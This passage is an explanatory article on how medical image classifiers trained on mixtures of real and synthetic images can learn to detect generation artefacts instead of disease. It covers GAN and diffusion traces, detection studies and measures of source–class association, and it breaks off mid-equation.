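# Shortcut learning from generation artefacts in synthetic medical images

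## Synthetic training images and the problem of shortcuts

Shortcut learning from generation artefacts can arise when developers train a medical image classifier on a mixture of real images, which are taken from patients, and synthetic images, which are produced by a generative model. Generative models can leave traces in their images that scanners, cameras and ultrasound probes do not leave. These traces are called generation artefacts, and some are invisible to the eye. If most of the synthetic images in a training set belong to one diagnostic class, a classifier can score well by detecting the artefacts, even if it learns little or nothing about the disease.

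### How developers train and score a classifier

An image classifier uses an image's pixels to assign a probability to each class, such as "benign" or "malignant". In medical imaging, it is usually a convolutional neural network, which passes the image through many layers of small learned filters. The network is trained on batches of labelled images. For each batch, it predicts the labels, a loss function measures how far the predictions are from the true labels, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss. Nothing in this process requires the network to use features of lungs or tumours, so it can learn any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss.

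Developers normally divide their images into a training set for fitting the model's parameters, a tuning set for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training, and a test set that they keep aside until the end. They usually split the images at random, so the test images share whatever peculiarities the training images have.

Four measures recur in this literature. Accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier labels correctly. Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that it labels as diseased. Specificity is the share of healthy images that it labels as healthy. All three depend on the threshold score above which the classifier labels an image as diseased. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy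 one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Accuracy is a misleading measure when a disease is rare. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), of which 1.2% were positive for pneumonia. A program that labelled every one of them negative would be nearly 99% accurate, with a sensitivity of zero. The study's network, trained on NIH images and with its threshold set to detect 95% of cases, had a specificity of 24.7%, an AUROC of 0.750 and an accuracy of 25.5%, far lower than that of the program that detects no cases. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 160 studies of synthetic medical images, nonetheless found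 that accuracy was the measure they reported most often.

### How generative models make images

In the same review, 119 of the 160 studies used a generative adversarial network (GAN) and 28 used a diffusion model. The share using diffusion models has grown in recent years.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the first of these designs. It pairs two networks. The generator turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator receives an image $x$, real or generated, and outputs $D(x)$, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Training adjusts the two in alternation on a single quantity,

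$$V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))],$$

which the discriminator's updates push up and the generator's updates push down. The paper compares the pair to police and counterfeiters. It also proves that the game has one optimum, at which generated images follow exactly the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator can do no better than answer 1/2 every time. A generator that got there would leave no artefact for any classifier to find. But the proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, and Goodfellow and colleagues themselves note that a practical generator can represent only a limited family of distributions.

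A diffusion model works by removing noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, took training images and added random noise to them in 1,000 small steps, until practically nothing of the picture remained. The noisy image at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the steps go on. A network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $\epsilon$. To make a new image, the developer starts from pure noise and lets the network take a little of it away at each step. Both kinds of model also accept conditions, such as a class label or a line of text, so a developer can order images of one particular disease.

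### Why medical developers want them

Real medical images are scarce. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues give as reasons the rarity of some conditions, strict privacy rules, fragmented storage and the work of annotating images. The shortage is worst for rare diseases, new infections and groups such as children, according to *Diffusion Model-based Medical Image Generation as a Potential Data Augmentation Strategy*. In an extreme case, *One-shot synthesis of rare gastrointestinal lesions improves diagnostic accuracy and clinical training* (2025) describes a method for generating a set of endoscopy images of a rare lesion from a single real image.

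Privacy is a separate reason to use synthetic scans, since they show no actual patient and hospitals could, in principle, share them freely. But generators overfit badly when they have little training data, a risk that *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026) stresses for medical data, and an overfitted generator may reproduce parts of the images it was supposed to replace. Developers most want synthetic images for rare diseases, for which they also have the least data to train a generator.

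Data are seldom equally scarce for all classes. Healthy subjects usually outnumber patients, and a network may end up treating the small class as noise, as *High-resolution conditional MR image synthesis through the PACGAN framework* notes. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings*, a study of clinical records, reports that the model usually drifts towards predicting the majority class, much like the program that always answers "no pneumonia", so its accuracy looks high but its sensitivity to the rare outcome is minimal.

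Developers have several ways to correct for class imbalance. They can weight errors on rare-class images more heavily in the loss, or adjust the network's outputs for how common each class is. *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) lists these and other options. They can also repeat the rare images, or rotate and brighten them, but the results still come from the same few patients. A generative model could produce new examples with some variety in shape and texture. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Models for Medical Image Creation and Translation*, describe adding generated images to minority classes as an established response to imbalance, and *Strategies for Class-Imbalanced Learning in Multi-Sensor Medical Imaging* gives the example of magnetic resonance images of liver tumours.

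Rare-class augmentation adds synthetic images only to the class that has too few real ones. A developer with 10,000 healthy scans and 200 diseased ones would normally generate only diseased scans, because generating more healthy ones would take computing time and restore the imbalance that augmentation was meant to remove.

### Shortcuts and confounding

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. In its toy example, a network had to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but guessed at random once the shapes appeared elsewhere. This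 differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises peculiarities of its training images and then does badly on held-out images from the same pool. A network that relies on a shortcut does well on those held-out images, because the cue predicts the class there too.

Confounding is a common source of shortcuts. In *Causal bootstrapping*, Little and Badawy (2020) use "confounder" to mean a common cause of the label and the image. They built a set of handwritten digits in which brightness was tied to whether the digit was a 2 or a 6. A standard classifier trained on this set reached 96% accuracy on new digits with the same tie, but 58%, not far above chance, on digits whose brightness was unrelated to their identity.

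The best-documented medical case of shortcut learning involves only real images. Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the NIH, Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The team trained a neural network on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. It reached an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two systems, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images, which were not used in training.

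The figure of 0.931 was due in good part to information about where each X-ray came from. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test set. When the team tested the same network within each hospital system separately, so that differences between hospitals could not help, its AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

A second network, trained only to identify the hospital system, was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One strong cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Covering the token would probably not have helped much, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty. Within Mount Sinai, a network could also separate emergency-department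 images from ward images without error. The two departments used machines from different makers, and the stored emergency images had black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they went through images by hand.

This shows that the cue was present and that using it could improve predictions. To test whether networks did use it, Zech and colleagues built artificial cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. They fixed the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two systems.

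| Pneumonia rate in the training cohort | AUROC, same two hospital systems | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

With equal rates, the internal score predicted the external one well. With unequal rates, the internal score rose sharply but the Indiana score did not. The network may also have become worse in Indiana, but this is less certain because the Indiana set held only 39 positive images and the confidence intervals of the two external scores overlap. The original network did learn something about pneumonia, since its score of 0.815 in Indiana was, if anything, above the 0.725 and 0.756 of networks trained on one hospital system alone. But the shortcut clearly inflated its internal score of 0.931, which would have misled a buyer who trusted it.

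Hospital system fits the definition of a confounder reasonably well because it affected both the image, through tokens, machines and image processing, and the label, through the kind of patient each system X-rayed and the way each dataset recorded a positive finding. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) presents such cases as a table of counts, with the class on one side and the confounder on the other. When the training images are concentrated in some cells and scarce in others, the confounder predicts the class, but that prediction goes wrong once the model is used on images with a different distribution.

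### When "synthetic" comes to mean "malignant"

When developers add synthetic images of a rare class, a model can use the source of an image as a shortcut, just as it can use the hospital. Suppose a developer has photographs of 1,000 benign moles and 100 melanomas, and generates 900 synthetic melanomas to balance the classes.

| | Benign | Malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 1,000 | 100 |
| Synthetic | 0 | 900 |

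The classes now balance, at 1,000 images each, but every synthetic image is malignant and ten out of eleven real ones are benign. A classifier that detected only a generation artefact, and labelled images with it malignant and those without it benign, would classify 1,900 of the 2,000 images correctly. A test set drawn at random from the same pool would also show about 95% accuracy. In a clinic, where every photograph is real, the classifier would label every mole benign. Its sensitivity would be zero, though its accuracy might still look respectable because most moles are harmless.

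Being synthetic is tied more closely to melanoma here than hospital was to pneumonia. Two thirds of the Mount Sinai images were negative, so a network that relied on hospital alone still made many mistakes there, but every synthetic image in the table is a melanoma. A network that labelled all synthetic images melanoma and all real ones benign would be wrong only on the 100 real melanomas, one in twenty of the training images. The developer also created this link, while fixing another problem. *Synthetic Simplicity* (Babu, Sathish and colleagues, 2024), which describes a controlled test on heart ultrasound, notes that medical imaging is particularly vulnerable to this because images of some classes, especially pathologies, are hard to obtain.

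## What marks a medical image as generated

Generation artefacts are traces that a generative model leaves and real acquisition does not. They need not lead a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. There are four kinds: mistakes in anatomy, traces in the fine structure of the pixels, a lack of variety across a set of images, and marks from the software that resizes and saves the files. Processing marks are a borderline case, because a developer could remove them without changing the generator. They belong here because a classifier can exploit them just as easily. If the hospital's images and the synthetic images went through different pipelines, the marks distinguish the two.

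### Mistakes in anatomy

Müller-Franzes, Niehues and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Beat GAN on Medical 2D Images*, compared their diffusion model, Medfusion, with three GANs, one each for photographs of the back of the eye, microscope images of bowel cancer, and chest X-rays. A real eye photograph shows only one optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but some of the GAN's photographs had two. The team saw no double discs in Medfusion's images. But on chest X-rays, both the GAN and Medfusion blurred the letters that technicians place in the image and gave devices such as pacemakers fuzzy or irregular edges.

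These errors differ in how useful they would be as shortcuts. A second optic disc is conclusive, but it appeared only in some images, so a classifier relying on it would miss most of the synthetic ones. Blurred lettering is a subtler clue, but it can appear on any X-ray with lettering. A classifier gains most from a clue that is common in synthetic images and rare in real ones, even if a doctor would hardly notice it.

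### Traces in the frequency spectrum

Other traces are too fine or too faint to see and are clearest when described by frequency. Any image is a sum of waves of brightness, each with a frequency in cycles per pixel. Low-frequency waves carry broad shapes such as the outline of the heart, while high-frequency waves carry edges, texture and noise. The highest frequency a pixel grid can hold is 0.5 cycles per pixel, at which the wave alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next. An image's power spectrum gives the strength of the wave at each frequency.

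**Periodic peaks** come from enlargement. Many generators first compute a small grid of numbers and then enlarge it in steps. Medfusion, for example, turns a 32 × 32 grid into a 256 × 256 image. Take one row of a small grid, $s[n]$, with spectrum $S(f)$. A common way to double its length is to put a zero after every value and then smooth the result with a short filter. Once the zeros are in, the spectrum is

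$$U(f) = \sum_n s[n]\,e^{-2\pi i f (2n)} = S(2f).$$

Since $S$ repeats with period 1, $S(2f)$ repeats with period 1/2. The row's content should now occupy only frequencies below 0.25, but a second copy appears between 0.25 and 0.5. The smoothing filter has to remove that copy. If the filter's response is $H(f)$, the spectrum of the enlarged row is $H(f)\,S(2f)$.

A short filter cannot remove the copy completely. For example, a filter that repeats each value has $|H(f)| = 2|\cos \pi f|$. A wave of 0.2 cycles per pixel in the small grid then produces the intended wave of 0.1 cycles per pixel in the large grid, with a weight of 1.90, and a copy at 0.4 cycles per pixel, with a weight of 0.62, about a third as strong.

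Filters with learned weights can leave a pattern even on areas of constant brightness. The copy of a constant lies at exactly 0.5 cycles per pixel, where a filter with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ has the response $a - b + c$. Unless training makes $b$ equal to $a + c$, a flat grey region gets a faint alternation of light and dark. Each further doubling halves the frequency of the existing pattern, copies it and adds a new alternation. Three doublings can therefore leave peaks at every multiple of 1/8 cycle per pixel. Together they form a pattern that repeats every eight pixels, which in two dimensions is a grid. Müller-Franzes and colleagues saw an artificial grid in some of the GAN's microscope images, which may be an unusually strong case of the same effect.

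Such peaks do not prove that an image is synthetic. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, so a compressed photograph of a real patient can have peaks at the same frequencies.

**Decoder traces** arise in diffusion models that work on compressed images, as Medfusion does. An encoder compresses each training image into a small grid, the diffusion process learns to produce such grids, and a decoder expands them into full images. A 32 × 32 grid with eight channels holds 8,192 numbers, from which the decoder has to produce 65,536 pixels, so some information is lost. Training mostly minimises average error, so fine detail that is weak and hard to predict is lost first, and the image loses power at high frequencies.

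Müller-Franzes and colleagues passed real images through the encoder and decoder without any diffusion. Structural similarity to the originals, where 1 is a perfect copy, averaged 0.994 for chest X-rays, 0.981 for eye images and 0.901 for microscope images. But small veins on the optic disc had changed, colours in the microscope images had shifted and the letters on X-rays had blurred. The ready-made autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a model for everyday pictures, did not reproduce lead cables on chest X-rays properly. Medfusion's four-channel version had similar but milder faults, and only its eight-channel version reproduced the cables properly.

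The letters on a real patient's X-ray also blur when the image goes through Medfusion's decoder, so the blurred letters in Medfusion's generated X-rays need not come from the diffusion process.

**Missing scanner noise** can mark an image as generated. An X-ray detector counts photons, and the counts fluctuate randomly from pixel to pixel. If the fluctuations are independent and have equal variance, they add the same expected power at every frequency. Anatomy contributes mostly at low frequencies, so noise dominates near 0.5 cycles per pixel, and the spectrum of a real image levels off at a floor. Detector blur tilts this floor, and the tilt depends on the machine. A network cannot predict the individual fluctuations, so a decoder minimises its average error by leaving them out. The spectrum of its images then keeps falling where that of a real image levels off. Training against a discriminator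 pushes a generator to imitate the noise, but it has to match both the height and the tilt of the floor.

Signal processing explains why these traces arise, but not how strong they are in a particular medical generator. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) measured this indirectly by reducing each chest X-ray to six numbers: the mean and spread of its brightness, the entropy of its brightness histogram, the share of its spectral power between 0.25 and 0.5 cycles per pixel, the sharpness of its border relative to its interior, and the strength of the steps along an 8-pixel grid. A simple classifier using only these numbers separated real from synthetic images with an AUROC of 0.93 for one generator and 0.90 for another. This result does not separate the contribution of the two frequency-related measures from that of the other four, but it shows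 that crude statistics can reveal the source quite well.

### Lack of variety

Only a set of images can lack variety, but a GAN's discriminator scores each image separately. A generator can therefore do well for a while by turning every random input into one of a few convincing images, a failure called mode collapse.

Müller-Franzes and colleagues measured variety as recall, roughly the share of real images that have synthetic images close to them once a standard network has turned both into lists of features. Precision is the share of synthetic images that lie close to real ones. The GAN for microscope images had a precision of 0.64, almost the same as Medfusion's 0.66, but a recall of 0.02 against Medfusion's 0.41. The GAN's images were individually plausible but covered almost none of the range of real tissue. Even Medfusion's recall was no higher than 0.41 on any of the three collections.

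A classifier can use repetition among synthetic images without detecting a flaw in any one of them. If 900 synthetic melanomas are variations on 20 patterns, a network can learn the 20 patterns and label anything close to them malignant. The danger is greatest when synthetic images are used to augment a rare class, because the generator has few examples to learn from.

### Marks from processing

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, exported real X-rays from their hospital's archive as high-quality JPEG files, while the image generators they used produced PNG files. JPEG compression discards some fine detail and can leave faint steps between blocks of pixels, whereas PNG compression loses nothing. The difference probably mattered little in their study, because the judges were radiologists, but a network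 trained on the same two sets might have told them apart by compression alone.

Resizing also leaves marks, because shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels and changes the high frequencies in its spectrum. In the study by Shahriyar and colleagues, one generator's images were already stored at 256 × 256 pixels, while the real X-rays were larger and the team had to shrink them to that size, so the two sets had been processed differently even though their final dimensions matched.

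Bit depth, which sets how many grey levels a file can hold, is a less obvious marker. Scanners often record thousands of levels, while ordinary image files hold 256. If a program stretches the contrast of an image with only 128 levels over all 256, every second level stays empty and the brightness histogram looks like a comb. A generator computes continuous values and rounds them to the nearest level, which leaves no such gaps, though a person would see no difference between the two images.

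Marks of this kind also separate real images from each other. The reversed emergency X-rays from Mount Sinai are one example.

### Cues that a generator copies

Generators also reproduce biases in their training data, and these are not generation artefacts. If dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside moles that worry them, many photographs of melanomas will include one, and a generator trained on those photographs will draw rulers too. A classifier may then use the ruler as a shortcut to "malignant", but the ruler does not show that an image is synthetic. Real melanoma photographs also contain rulers, so removing the synthetic images would not remove the shortcut.

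One object can contain both a feature copied from real images and an artefact of generation. Pacemakers appear in synthetic chest X-rays because they appear in real ones, but the fuzzy edges of the synthetic pacemakers are an artefact.

The best evidence that generators copy the peculiarities of a collection comes from everyday pictures. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) took a million images from each of three large collections and trained a network to name the collection an image came from. It was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They then trained a separate diffusion model on each collection and repeated the test with only generated images, and accuracy was 77.6%. All three models had the same design, so the network could not have told their images apart by marks common to all diffusion models. The differences it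 detected probably came mostly from what each model had learned from its own collection, though some may have come from slight differences between the trained models themselves.

### What doctors notice

How well doctors recognise synthetic images depends heavily on the generator. Ioanovici, Feier and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, showed 32 Romanian gastroenterologists 24 pictures of colon polyps and asked whether each was real, synthetic, or augmented, meaning a real picture that software had flipped, cropped or recoloured. The doctors recognised images from CycleGAN, a GAN that translates pictures from one style into another, in 128 of 128 judgements. They recognised images from a diffusion model in 29 of 128, fewer than the 43 or so that random answers would give. Residents were right 62.3% of the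 time over all images and senior doctors 59.8%, so experience made no clear difference. But the test had only four images from each generator, so the difference between generators may be due in large part to the particular pictures.

Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Eyes Tell the Truth*, ran a larger test, GazeVal, with 16 radiologists. They used 30 real chest X-rays and 30 from RoentGen, a diffusion model that produces X-rays from text. Another radiologist had already removed the most unrealistic synthetic images. The participants first diagnosed all 60 images without knowing that some were synthetic, and their findings agreed with the original reports about equally often for real images (55%) and synthetic ones (59%). About ten days later, they learned that some were synthetic and sorted the images into real and synthetic. On average, they correctly identified 86% of the real images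 and 74% of the synthetic ones. Sorting took about 8 seconds per image, compared with about 30 for diagnosis.

When the researchers took the majority answer from the 16 given for each image, it was right for 96.7% of the images. The paper's abstract gives nearly the same figure as the share of generated images that radiologists identified as fake, which makes individual radiologists seem far more accurate than 74%. The most common signs that an image was generated were in the bones, medical devices, blood vessels and fine lung texture.

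RoentGen did better in a second study. In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays*, Schuit, Parra and Besa (2025) showed three radiologists pairs of X-rays, one real and one generated by either RoentGen or a GAN, and asked which was synthetic. The radiologists declined to choose in about 42% of cases and were right in 50.4% of the rest, which is about chance. The images were 256 × 256 pixels, compared with 512 × 512 in GazeVal, and the smaller size may have hidden some clues. Two of the three radiologists were also still in training.

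The exceptions in that study are more relevant to shortcuts than the average. When the prompt asked RoentGen for a chest without lung opacity, the radiologists identified the synthetic image in 80.0% of the pairs on which they reached a decision, largely because the generator tended to cut off part of the lungs. When the prompt asked for a chest without an enlarged heart, the figure was 65.9%, and the clue was that the image looked too dark, as if the X-rays had passed through too little tissue. The strength of an artefact can therefore depend on the diagnosis requested in the prompt. The two less experienced radiologists also mistook real images for synthetic ones because they did not recognise the pacemakers, clips and catheters in them.

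Wang and colleagues tested two newer, general-purpose generators, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview. Four radiologists judged 320 real X-rays and 1,280 synthetic ones, one at a time, without knowing the proportions. They recognised 45.0% of the synthetic images and accepted 92.4% of the real ones. They recognised 56.1% of the images generated from a text description alone, but only 34.0% of those for which the model was also given a real, normal X-ray. Each radiologist then saw the images of this second type that they had missed, each beside a real X-ray. They picked the synthetic image in 79.1% of pairs for the OpenAI model and 84.4% for the Google model, where guessing would give 50%. Many of the clues had been visible in the first test, but the radiologists had no real image beside them for comparison.

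Radiologists also identify more synthetic images when they expect to find them. Chingarande (2026), in *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, an essay on medical ethics, cites a study by Tordjman and colleagues in which 17 radiologists identified 41% of synthetic chest X-rays without prompting and 75% after learning that the set contained some. The essay says a GAN generated the images, but the study's title refers to ChatGPT, so these second-hand figures call for some caution.

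### What a network detects

Unlike the radiologists, a network is trained on thousands of examples, and if the class label matches the source, each label also indicates whether the image is real or generated.

Shahriyar and colleagues measured how well real and synthetic X-rays can be told apart using a network that was never trained to detect synthetic images. They used DINOv3, a large vision network trained on images from the web, and left its parameters unchanged. DINOv3 turned each X-ray into a list of numbers, or features, and the team fitted a linear probe, which is a single weighted sum of those features, to separate real from synthetic. A probe this simple can succeed only if the features already distinguish the two clearly.

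They fitted the probe on 1,500 real X-rays from the NIH and 1,500 images attributed to Cheff, a diffusion model for chest X-rays. To set a threshold, they scored another $n = 3{,}000$ real NIH images. If $s_i$ are those scores and $s(x)$ is the score of a new image, they computed

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n + 1}$$

and flagged the image as synthetic if $p(x)$ was at most 0.05. In practice, this means flagging an image if no more than 149 of the 3,000 real ones scored as high. The rule should flag about 5% of new real images, provided that they come from the same population as the 3,000.

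On new NIH images the probe did slightly better than that, flagging 110 of 2,297 (4.8%). It detected all 1,000 Cheff images in the test set and 4,677 of 5,000 images (93.5%) from SynthCheX, a public set made with a different generator whose images were not used to fit the probe.

The team also tried to separate the images by visible quality. They had MedGemma, Google's medical model for images and text, rate how well each X-ray showed the anatomy and how severe its visible flaws were, then fitted a classifier to those ratings. At the same nominal 5% false-alarm rate, this classifier detected 1.3% of the Cheff images and 2.0% of the SynthCheX images. The classifier using six pixel statistics, which contain no information about anatomy, detected 60.3% and 55.6%.

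None of these studies gave the same images to doctors and to a network, and MedGemma is an imperfect substitute for a radiologist. The gap in detection is still wide enough to matter in practice. If radiologists cannot spot synthetic images, a developer learns very little from this about whether a classifier can.

Ordinary JPEG compression made the probe less accurate. On a panel of 1,000 images from each set, the AUROC for separating SynthCheX from NIH images fell from 0.987 to 0.841 after the team compressed all the images at quality 75. Compression raised the scores of real images, so at the old threshold the probe flagged 820 of the 1,000 real images as synthetic, along with 987 of the 1,000 synthetic ones. When the researchers set a new threshold using compressed real images, false alarms fell to 65, but the probe detected only 486 of the synthetic images.

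Shrinking the images to 128 pixels and enlarging them again had a similar effect, with an AUROC of 0.828. This removes most of what lies above 0.25 cycles per pixel, but the loss of that range does not account for the whole drop in performance, because the probe had been trained only on unprocessed images and was unfamiliar with processed ones. When the team trained a version on five differently processed copies of each image, it detected an average of 15 percentage points more of the SynthCheX images across 13 kinds of processing. Even without this training, the probe ranked a synthetic image above a real one more than four times out of five after compression or shrinking.

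### Generation or hospital?

In that study's last test, Shahriyar and colleagues applied the probe, with its NIH threshold, to 957 real X-rays from Open-I, a collection from Indiana University. The probe wrongly flagged 568 of them (59.4%) as synthetic.

All the real images that the probe had learned from came from the NIH. If a generator had learned from other hospitals' X-rays, then "synthetic" and "not from the NIH" would describe the same images, and a source classifier could score well by detecting either. The way to separate the two explanations is to test the combinations that were missing from its training. Suppose that it learned from real images from hospital A and synthetic images from a generator trained on hospital B:

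| | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | used in training, as "real" | if flagged, it detects generation |
| Hospital B | if flagged, it detects the hospital | used in training, as "synthetic" |

Open-I partly matches the lower left cell, but its images come from a third hospital instead of hospital B. The result indicates that this probe responded strongly to where an image came from. Shahriyar and colleagues accept this and describe their probes as "statistical collection discriminators" that may depend on acquisition and compression.

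The hospital is probably not the whole explanation, though. When the team replaced DINOv3 with the image encoder from MedGemma, which had trained on medical images, the probe caught nearly the same number of SynthCheX images (4,673) but flagged only 15.9% of Open-I. The six pixel statistics, at a threshold that caught more than half of the synthetic images, flagged 2.8% of Open-I. So these synthetic images differ measurably from the NIH images in ways that real images from Indiana do not. Some of these differences may come from processing, since the Cheff images had never gone through the shrinking applied to the real ones.

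Knowing each generator's training data would help narrow down what marks its images as generated, but the records are incomplete. For the Cheff images, the exact model version, random seeds and prompts are lost. The SynthCheX release does not link its images to the patients or reports behind them. The makers of the commercial models that Wang and colleagues tested do not fully disclose their training data, and the real X-rays in that study all came from one hospital. Synthetic images became harder to recognise when the model started from one of that hospital's X-rays, perhaps because the X-ray supplied the local look as well as plausible anatomy.

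The comparison by Müller-Franzes and colleagues best separates generation artefacts from differences between hospitals, because each generator was trained on the same collection that supplied the real images: AIROGS for eyes, CRCDX for bowel cancer and CheXpert for chests. Hospital differences therefore cannot explain the double optic discs, the grid or the blurred letters.

The distinction affects which errors a diagnostic classifier makes if it has learned to associate the source with the disease. The mole example assumed that real images never trigger the cue, so the classifier always erred towards "benign". If a new hospital's images triggered the cue as often as the Open-I images triggered the DINOv3 probe, a classifier that relied on the cue would label about 59% of that hospital's patients as diseased, whether or not they were ill.

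## Measuring the link between source and class

The source–label association is the degree to which knowing an image's source, real or synthetic, tells you its class in the training set. A developer can work it out from four counts before training anything:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real | $a$ | $b$ |
| Synthetic | $c$ | $d$ |

Source and class are independent if the two classes occur in the same ratio among the real images as among the synthetic ones, so that $a/b = c/d$. A classifier then gains nothing by detecting the source. Otherwise, source and class are associated. Several measures quantify this association, and they can give very different results for the same table.

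### The mixing parameter

Babu and colleagues built training sets in which a single number, α, controls the association. The two classes are equally large. A fraction α of class 1 is real and the rest is synthetic, while a fraction α of class 2 is synthetic and the rest is real. As shares of the whole training set, the counts are:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real | $\alpha/2$ | $(1-\alpha)/2$ |
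| Synthetic | $(1-\alpha)/2$ | $\alpha/2$ |

At α = 1, class 1 is entirely real and class 2 entirely synthetic. At α = 0 it is the other way round, and at α = 0.5 each class is half real.

The simplest measure is the accuracy of a source-only rule, a hypothetical classifier that uses only the image's source. If α is above one half, the rule does best by assigning real images to class 1 and synthetic images to class 2, which is correct for a fraction α of all images. If α is below one half, the opposite assignment is best and is correct for a fraction 1 − α. The rule's accuracy is therefore max(α, 1 − α).

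The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

$$\varphi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

It is 0 when source and class are independent, and 1 or −1 when the source determines the class. In the table above, each row and column sums to one half, so the formula reduces to $\alpha^2 - (1-\alpha)^2 = 2\alpha - 1$.

Mutual information is the amount of uncertainty about the class that disappears once you know the source. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability $p$ is

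$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. With equal classes you start with 1 bit. Once you know the source, you can name the class with probability α of being right, so $H(\alpha)$ bits remain and the mutual information is $1 - H(\alpha)$.

| α | Accuracy of the source-only rule | φ | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
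| 0.6 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Mutual information can make weak associations seem negligible because it grows roughly with the square of φ. At α = 0.6 it is only 0.03 bits, although the source-only rule is ten percentage points more accurate than guessing. Only φ also gives the direction of the association. At α = 0.1, φ is −0.8, while the other two measures have the same values as at α = 0.9.

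### Unequal tables

α can seldom describe the table that rare-class augmentation produces, because Babu and colleagues' scheme always makes the two smaller cells the same size. The mole example has 1,000 real benign images, 100 real malignant ones and 900 synthetic malignant ones, so its two smaller cells hold 100 real malignant images and no synthetic benign ones.

The rule "synthetic means malignant" scores 95% on this pool, as it would at α = 0.95, but misses every real melanoma. Phi is 0.90, almost the same as at α = 0.95, and this is the highest value possible when 1,100 real and 900 synthetic images are divided into two equal classes. Mutual information is 0.76 bits, slightly more than the 0.71 at α = 0.95, because every synthetic image is malignant and the class is uncertain only for real images.

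The measures diverge much further when the classes are unequal. In one of the artificial cohorts that Zech and colleagues built, 9% of the 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 1% of the 10,000 from the NIH had pneumonia. The hospital is the source here. The most accurate rule based only on the hospital predicts "no pneumonia" for everyone, since even at Mount Sinai most patients do not have it. Its accuracy is 95%, the same as without the hospital information, so this measure shows no association. Phi is 0.18 and the mutual information is 0.03 bits. Yet the network trained on this cohort reached an AUROC of 0.860 on the two hospital systems, compared with 0.739 for the network trained on equal rates.

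When the classes differ in size, it is more informative to measure how well the source ranks images of ill patients above the rest. Ranking this cohort by hospital alone would give an AUROC of 0.71. Mutual information is also easier to interpret as a share of the initial uncertainty about the class, which is only 0.29 bits when 5% of patients are ill. Knowing the hospital removes about a tenth of that uncertainty.

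### How the source undoes the balancing

The developer in the mole example generated 900 melanomas so that the classifier would stop favouring the common class. If the classifier can detect an image's source, the added images may not help at all. This argument is based on a calculation for an ideal learner, one that estimates every probability in the training pool correctly, rather than on measurements of a trained network.

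Let $m$ stand for everything a photograph shows of the mole itself. By Bayes' rule, the odds of malignancy are the evidence from the mole multiplied by the starting odds. For a learner that cannot tell real from synthetic images, the starting odds are those of the whole pool:

$$\frac{P(\text{malignant}\mid m)}{P(\text{benign}\mid m)} = \frac{p(m\mid \text{malignant})}{p(m\mid \text{benign})}\times\frac{1000}{1000}.$$

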